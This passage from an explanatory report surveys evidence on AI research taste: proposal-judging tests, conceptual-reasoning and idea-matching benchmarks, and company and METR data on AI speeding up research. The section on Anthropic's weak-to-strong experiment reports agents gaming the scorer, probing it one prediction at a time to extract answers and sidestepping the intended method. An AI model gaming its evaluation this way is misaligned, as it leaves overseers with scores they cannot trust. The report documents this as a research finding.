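The models also tended to favor proposals that answered the question well, although they were instructed to judge the ideas on their own merits. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs with different questions but only 31% of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an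 average of 17 points. Fable 5's score rose to 47%, which is still only about chance. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so its original score of 31% could have been bad luck.

Other results suggest that the models could detect what the researchers valued but gave it too little weight. Baig and colleagues asked models to judge which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. For five leading models, the novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own choices and only weakly with the researchers' preferences. A model might have agreed with the researchers more often if it had picked whichever proposal it rated as more novel. Giving novelty too little weight would be easier to fix than being unable to recognise it.

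Showing the models examples of the researchers' past opinions did not reliably help. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often used the examples to find crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules may help predict one person's scores, but they aren't a general sense of what makes a good project.

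A reader on LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Baig and colleagues accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, researchers who felt confident and saw a gap of at least two points agreed with outsiders on only 59% of pairs with different questions. A researcher working alone might therefore do little better than Fable 5, although those weren't the same pairs as in the final test.

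Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that combines three tests of reasoning about questions people have to settle mainly by argument, because evidence is scarce and nobody can verify the answer. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

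| Test | What the model does | Source of the correct answer | Weight | Highest realistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | Expert opinion | 60% | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences | Rules of logical consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers decision theory questions | Answer key | 20% | about 100 |

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Topics include ethics, decision theory and risks from AI. Models judge the objections rather than the positions, because experts who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree that a particular objection to it is confused.

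One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection that the first premise already contains an "ought" is wrong, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejects morality altogether could accept it. A better objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated the objections from 0 to 1, giving the first 0, 0 and 0.05 and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9 and praised it as insightful.

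The experts rate each argument on seven dimensions, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and how good it is overall. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every argument 0.2 lower than the experts did would still score 100, because a constant difference doesn't affect the correlation. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the test averages several attempts because a model's ratings can vary between them.

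ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) checks whether a model's opinions fit together. Suppose one copy of a model says there is a 60% chance that some AI system will be conscious by 2040, and another copy says there is a 70% chance that this will happen and that most philosophers will accept it. At least one answer must be wrong, because the second event can't happen without the first. The index uses 567 such checks that people have approved. If a model is inconsistent, some of its opinions must be faulty, though it could pass every check and still be wrong about everything.

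DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Epoch AI explains that they involve situations where an agent's choice reveals what similar agents will do. For example, if two identical copies of a program face the same choice and always decide the same way, a copy that chooses the left door can infer that the other did too. Random guessing scores 40% and Fable 5 scores 98%, so this part of the index is nearly saturated.

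### Why these experts agree more

LMCA's raters agreed with each other much more than the researchers who scored proposals did. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate the same 52 arguments and then discuss them for seven or eight hours. They measured disagreement with a weighted average across the dimensions, where 0 is a perfect match. Before the discussion, each person's ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 from the group's final average, while those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.17 away. The comparison favours the people a little, because their final ratings are part of the average.

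Two raters could hold opposite views on whether a conclusion was true and still agree on how strong the argument for it was. Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. Three remained, including one about whether a thought experiment was intuitively convincing.

The raters may agree partly because they work together. They share a detailed rubric, wrote some of the arguments themselves, and acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more. One of them, Emery Cooper, has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so, as with the research proposals, a model can raise its score a lot by matching one person's judgment.

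But the tasks also differ. Nearly everything needed to judge the Aunt Dahlia argument is on the page, whereas a researcher judging a research proposal has to predict what the experiments will find and how much the results will matter. These predictions were a common source of disagreement.

### A steady rise

Because LMCA's expert ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge could not match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate that such a judge would score about 85, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues report that scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and they loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about August 2027.

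General ability was a good predictor of how models ranked on an earlier version of LMCA. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same company, and larger models usually beat smaller ones. GPT-5 had less than half the error of random guessing, while the weakest models were no better than guessing.

Extended reasoning usually made little difference, though. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better with it and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are checkable, and that the skill doesn't carry over well to philosophical arguments. This supports Wei's view that progress concentrates on checkable tasks. Yet scores on the index kept rising after those experiments, so either some of the skill carried over or companies found other ways to raise them.

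Some of the rise could come from models getting better at recognising style. In the earlier version, long arguments written by the team were almost always strong, and arguments written by models were disproportionately weak. A model could therefore do fairly well by guessing who wrote each argument.

The trend is compatible with general benchmarks predicting the rate of improvement, because Epoch AI's general index has also risen fairly steadily since 2024. But any two steady rises will appear to match, so a better test would be a period when one of them changed speed. Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of taste sped up relative to the general index in December 2025, but the Conceptual Reasoning Index has no obvious bend at that point. Judging arguments and directing experiments may therefore improve at different rates. The scales could also hide a change, since a correlation approaching its ceiling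 has little room to accelerate.

### Fable 5 or Opus 5?

Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 60% to 51% on research proposals, but Opus 5 leads on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. General benchmarks don't show which model should have the better judgment, because each model leads on some of them. Anthropic described Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 when it released Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5 does better on many outside benchmarks. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists several office-work tests on which Opus 5 leads. Opus 5 also scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, where The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20%.

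Noise is the simplest explanation for the disagreement. Fable 5's nine-point lead on research proposals amounts to about eight pairs out of 92. The lead also disappeared when Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinion instead of a prediction of a particular researcher's score. Opus 5 then got 62% and Fable 5 got 60%. This change arguably makes the test closer to one of taste.

Fable 5 refuses some questions, which complicates the comparison. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators replaced the refusals with another model's answers. Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers, which probably brought the two models' scores on the index closer together. On the research proposals, refusals affected only about 5% of Fable 5's results.

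The difference in subject probably matters less, because LMCA includes arguments about AI risk, and safety researchers need to reason about the same issues. The difference in ability seems more important. A model can be good at finding the flaw in an argument and still be bad at predicting which experiment will produce a useful result, just as a scientist who is an excellent critic of papers may choose dull projects. Researchers could test this by having the same experts rate each proposal's reasoning separately from its promise. If models matched the experts' ratings of reasoning but not of promise, the gap would come from choosing projects rather than from the subject.

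The scores on research proposals so far provide little evidence about whether general ability predicts this kind of taste. Across the 11 models with scores on both TASTE and Epoch AI's general index, the rank correlation is about 0.04, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 for ordinary benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 is 18 points below Fable 5 on the index but only four percentage points behind it on proposals. However, the proposal scores vary no more than they would by chance, so they can't correlate reliably with anything. Several hundred independent pairs would be needed to tell whether there is no correlation or whether noise is obscuring one.

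### Does agreeing with experts show taste?

Agreement with experts is useful whether or not it counts as taste. A model that could predict a supervisor's opinion of a proposal could give students feedback in seconds, leaving the supervisor more time for the hardest proposals. If experts are usually right, such a model would also choose good projects.

Experts may have taste even when their agreement is low. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If each is right 62% of the time, they agree only 53% of the time, as the researchers did before their discussions. An agreement rate of 77% means each is right about 87% of the time.

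On these assumptions, a perfect judge would match the researchers' answers only 87% of the time, because 13% of those answers are wrong. A model that scored 77% would be as good as a typical expert after a discussion, and one that scored 87% would be far better. But the scores alone couldn't confirm that such a model was right when it disagreed with the experts. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be the experts' mistakes.

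The calculation fails if the experts share wrong beliefs, since they can then agree without being right. Even the majority vote of the experts in Wen and colleagues' study was no better than chance. If everyone in a field overrates a fashionable technique, a model that has learned to agree with them will overrate it too. As with citation counts, a model will also score lower for recognising an unpopular idea that turns out to be important, which is when good taste matters most.

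In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two model-written proposals, which they had chosen as the best of 40, in a real selection round for the Fellows Program. Expert reviewers ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team thinks the better result partly reflects models' ability to write good proposals and partly how little reviewers can tell in the limited time they have.

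Finding out who is right by carrying out the proposals would take a lot of work. Each proposal is meant to occupy two people for four months, so testing both proposals in just ten of the pairs would take more than 13 years of one person's work. Even after that, it might take years to learn whether some of the projects were worth doing, because they concern the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet.

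## Research ideas compared with what scientists went on to publish

One team has carried out 43 research ideas about language models, but it first compared AI and human ideas as written proposals. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their source, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

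The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study. The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team used half of the reviews to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* and randomly gave each an idea from their chosen topics. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could not change the core method. Reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

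| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but there were so few projects that this could be luck. People working on AI ideas spent an average of about 19 fewer hours on them, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

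The agent was therefore better at writing impressive proposals than at finding ideas that worked. This is weak evidence about current models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, but it is a good reason to distrust any test in which people judge ideas only by reading them.

### Predicting the papers of 2026

An easier way to check AI research ideas is to see whether scientists later pursue the same ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems (making models run and train efficiently), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The team gave AI agents a searchable collection of papers published by the end of 2025, then compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

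The first measure, citation matching, compares the citations in proposals with those in human papers. Suppose a 2026 paper cites older papers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a proposal cites 1, 2, 3 and 5. Together they cite five papers and have three in common, so their similarity is 3/5, or 60%. If a second 2026 paper has no citations in common with the proposal, the proposal's similarity to its closest human paper is still 60%, but the human papers' average similarity to their closest proposal is only 30%. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 40%. Agents that all write about one popular subject will therefore score badly, because most human papers will have no close match.

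The second measure, idea matching, compares what the documents propose. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model checks, heading by heading, whether any of them matches the paper.

Rarer agreements count for more in the score. If a fraction p of human papers agree with a similar human paper under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ p. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with a similar paper, which gives a weight of 1.8, but only 4% share an approach, which gives 4.6. A paper scores about 27% if its problem and motivation appear among the proposals but its approach and plan do not.

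Because human papers also rarely match one another closely, Zhong and colleagues score each 2026 paper against the others and call the result the human level. On idea matching, the human level is between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area. The AI proposals average about 2%, or 18% of the human level. On citation matching, the proposals reach about 26% of the human level. No model reaches half the human level on either measure in any area.

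The comparison behind these percentages puts the agents at a disadvantage. Scientists who published in July 2026 could read and respond to work from that spring, while the agents could search only papers from before January. Each human paper could also match any of at least 1,135 others, whereas each group of agents wrote only 300 proposals. To test the effect of this difference, Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were human papers. The match rate rose slowly and levelled off well below the human rate, so the smaller number of proposals explains only part of the gap. Grant applications that researchers wrote in December 2025 would be a fairer comparison, because the applicants could not have read papers from 2026 either.

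### Finding a direction and finding an approach

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a community works on, but seldom the concrete approaches it takes. They labelled the tasks and methods in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research. When agents could read one another's earlier proposals, they missed 5.5% of the tasks and 8.9% of the methods in human papers, with common ones given more weight, but they missed half of the combinations of task and method.

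These labels are broad, though. Hundreds of different projects could fit the task "agent benchmarking," for example. Idea matching is stricter, and the table shows how often human-written papers on automated research had a match when each agent was assigned a topic.

| Heading | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
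| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched less than a fifth as many problems as other human papers did, so it mostly missed the specific questions researchers were asking, and it fell even further behind on approaches and plans. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, reached about a third of the human level on everything except plans. The agents can name the right general area, but the evidence that approaches are their main weakness varies by model.

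A proposal can also differ from the human approach without being worse. Some language models contain many "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the text, and loading an expert that isn't in fast memory takes time. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrain the component that picks the experts so that it favours recently used ones. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B instead leaves the model unchanged and predicts which experts it will need, so that the computer can load them early. Another proposal from the same model takes the human paper's approach. Only the second proposal counts as a match on approach, but nobody has shown that predicting the experts would work less well.

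To judge quality separately, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for the expected chance of success.

Part of that 20-point gap may come from the study's design. Reviewers saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that its method worked. They also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so any bias against AI writing could have lowered the proposals' scores.

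### Does matching reward conformity?

Matching ideas to later papers, like counting citations, gives low scores to good ideas that few people pursue. Funding, fashion and researchers' available time also affect what a community publishes. Jiang (2026) used later papers to score AI ideas before Zhong and colleagues did, and acknowledges in *HindSight* that the method may undervalue ideas that open up entirely new directions.

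Zhong and colleagues reply that they use "research taste" descriptively, to mean the choices a community makes, and that a low matching score does not by itself make a proposal bad. They also argue that most unmatched proposals are not overlooked opportunities. Reviewers scored these proposals 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for matched proposals and 72 for human papers that matched no proposal.

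The first part of the reply is reasonable, but it implies that matching measures how well a model anticipates researchers rather than how good its judgment is. The second part is weaker, because the reviewers may share their community's blind spots and the matched and unmatched proposals had almost the same overall rating. An average over 48 unmatched proposals is also a poor way to find overlooked opportunities, since one excellent idea can be worth more than all the rest.

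### Why did an older model match more ideas?

The two models from 2025 reached about 26% of the human level on idea matching, while the four from 2026 reached 14%. Newer models generally score higher on benchmarks, so benchmark scores don't seem to predict how models rank on idea matching. The result also suggests that the models didn't match human ideas by remembering them, since the two older models' training data ended before any of the 2026 papers appeared.

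However, the older models' lead comes mostly from Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other 2025 model, did about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026. Reviewers also gave Llama 4 Scout's proposals by far the lowest overall rating, 23 out of 100, while the other five models scored between 36 and 47. Llama 4 Scout may score high on matching because it describes problems so generally that many papers fit the description. If so, its high score would be due to a flaw in the measure rather than a talent for choosing research.

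The choice of models also limits the result. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are among their developers' cheaper models, and Qwen3.8-27B is small. IdeaTaste included none of the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. It is therefore weak evidence against the claim that benchmark scores predict how models rank, and it can't show how well the best systems anticipate research. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep updating the benchmark, which could show whether matching scores improve at the same rate as other scores.

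A test of stronger models gave a less surprising ranking. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the earlier works cited by each of 643 published papers, without naming the paper. Each model proposed five ideas, and other AI models judged whether each idea matched the paper's.

| Model | Ideas that matched |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 12.8% |
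| Kimi K3 | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 5.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 also beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's general index, and few people would be surprised that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came top. This supports the idea that benchmarks predict how models rank, though no humans checked the AI judges' verdicts. The task also requires less taste than choosing a project from a whole field, because the authors' reading list reveals a lot about what they were working on.

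The team then had the four best models review one another's ideas and hold a tournament to choose five per paper. The share of ideas that matched rose to 36%, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55% to 57%. Selection mostly added matches for papers that a single model could already match.

### The same idea many times

Generating more ideas helps less if they are alike. Si and colleagues' agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates.

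Models also propose connecting separate lines of work more often than scientists do. For each of 11,683 published papers, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a few related earlier papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the need to make such a connection, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had confused. The team had asked the models to look for gaps across the papers, which may have encouraged them to make connections, but the preference persisted when the team changed the wording.

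Different models also produced similar ideas. Ideas from a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model for the same paper had a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the closest match in meaning. The human idea was less similar to either model's idea, at 0.72 for Qwen's and 0.78 for DeepSeek's. Asking several models for ideas may therefore add less variety than asking several people.

Letting models reason for longer made their ideas more predictable, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By contrast, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models without extended reasoning proposed scientific hypotheses similar to one another, while those from reasoning models were about as varied as those from people. The two results may be compatible, because Bao and colleagues measured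 how much the hypotheses differed in meaning, and ideas about different things can still be formed in the same way.

Prompting also makes a large difference. In IdeaTaste, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ideas on automated research scored only 13% for diversity when the model chose its own topics. Assigning topics raised the score to 62%, compared with 88% for human papers. So much of the sameness came from agents choosing the same topics, which people can partly correct by choosing topics for them.

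Scientists sometimes predict that an expected effect does not exist, for example that moving tomato plants to another bench will not change when they ripen. In Bao and colleagues' study, scientists made such predictions in only 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models made them even less often. In 91% of the cases where scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

### AI judges that seldom reject

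If AI models could recognise the few good ideas among thousands, it would matter less that most are poor or repetitive. Bao and colleagues tested this by asking scientists to rate AI hypotheses about puzzles from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings, mostly in biology and medicine, judging each hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it.

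Three AI judges rated the ideas on the same 1-to-9 scales. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any measure. The scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.67 and 4.36. Si and colleagues' human reviewers had also rated AI ideas as more novel, so the judges' scores may not simply reflect favouritism. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey rated only AI hypotheses and knew that AI had written them, so their ratings can't show how large the difference in novelty should be.

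Jiang's results give another reason to distrust AI judges on novelty. Among 100 ideas that an AI system wrote after searching the literature, those that an AI judge rated as more novel tended to match later papers less well, with a correlation of −0.29. In a second set, written without a search, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a broad game-theory framework that matched no later paper. Some of the highly rated ideas may have been too original for anyone to pursue within 30 months, so the correlation does not prove that the judge was wrong.

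Bao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the scientists' ratings. It agreed with a biologist 69% of the time about which of two hypotheses was more novel, while general models agreed 53% to 61% of the time when they compared the two directly. As with predicting which method would win, a small model with specialized training did better than general ones. But the general models dated from 2025, and today's strongest models might do better without such training.

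## How AI companies measure their own research

AI companies can judge AI's research ability by watching agents do research on AI itself, instead of relying on written proposals. Their data come closest to showing whether research improves as benchmark scores rise, although the companies choose what to measure and publish.

### Research problems with a score

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains an AI system. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. The speedup is easy to measure, but its value to research is harder to judge. It depends on how slow the original program was, and a company that has already tuned its own training code can't expect anything like a 52-fold gain. The test also doesn't require the model to decide what to improve.

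In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), Anthropic also gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to teach it. People may face a similar problem if they one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The teacher labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, often wrongly, and the agents looked for ways to train the student on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

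The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods recovered 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them.

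The comparison somewhat favored the agents. They could invent new methods and worked a combined 800 hours, while the people were adjusting existing methods. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring program without limit, so they could keep whatever happened to suit the test questions.

Results on new tasks and models are therefore more informative, and they were mixed. The team applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse on programming. The team also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The method had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here it improved the score by half a point,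 which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only the simplest way of drawing out the large model's own preferences.

Agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the programming questions, they wrote and ran tests of the code, which made the teacher's labels unnecessary. They also extracted some correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and patching them led to new ones. The team concludes that designing measures that agents can improve without cheating is replacing having ideas as the main difficulty in such research. Designing these measures also requires taste, because someone has to decide what is worth measuring.

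The experiment also offers some direct evidence on agents' taste. When the nine agents chose their own starting points, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction, progress was much faster and the final result was better. This small human contribution may not have required much insight, because the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues say it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity" if only results matter.

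Agents showed more judgment in running experiments. During development, prescribing a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing worked worse than prescribing none. With more freedom, the agents ran a small experiment first and did a full training run only if the idea held up. Having Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled turned out to be useless. Human reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had found the same problem with AI ideas once someone carried them out.

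### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Anthropic chose these problems because a program can score them. Researchers' everyday requests should be closer to real research, and OpenAI has published two sets of data on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days for every day worked by a person.

OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and how often agents finish it without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures.

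| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months, which matches the upward trend on benchmarks, but they are still lower than the benchmarks would suggest. METR's time horizon for the best models is about a working week, yet OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Some of this gap may come from impossible requests, which a benchmark's makers would normally remove.

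OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, but overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents.

Success also varies widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November tests that agents do best where progress is easy to check. Monitoring fits this pattern, since a failing run usually shows up in its metrics. Writing code to run models fits less well, because automated tests can check at least part of that code. Perhaps the tests miss much of what makes such code acceptable, as with the changes that maintainers rejected.

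OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The most common reason could be anything from a missing password to a bad choice of method. OpenAI does not separate these, although they are very different problems.

OpenAI's September data also break down agents' work by stage of research, using a classification by Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. In January, agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, with large increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

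The small share of planning is weak evidence that agents lack strategic taste, because OpenAI measured it by counting tokens, the fragments of words that models produce. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for the next project may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made every decision. OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents may be unable to do this work, or OpenAI may want people to keep doing it, since its stated aim is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

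The September success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, which is often harder to tell for a request to suggest a promising direction than for a request to fix a crash. The exclusion therefore probably removed many of the tasks that depend most on taste, so even success rates based on real work can mainly cover tasks that are easy to check.

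### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies have also asked their staff how much AI can do, but the answers are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

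Between August and October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth in scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
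|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. METR judges that the rate has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The evidence includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

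METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores more reliable than theirs. Which explanation is right matters more than the statistical error in either estimate.

The index adds some doubt because its points may not all represent equal improvements and, as METR notes, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But the index would have to be heavily distorted to make a slowdown look like a doubling.

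METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if growth is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% figure is the least certain of these. Epoch AI's index sped up about as much in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when agents could do little research. So a new training method can produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found. METR had to rule out such a method to attribute the acceleration it found to AI, and the evidence for ruling it out is mostly private.

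Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Readers would need that information to tell whether taste is limiting research progress.

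An earlier statement by Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below 1.97.

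### What faster scores imply about research

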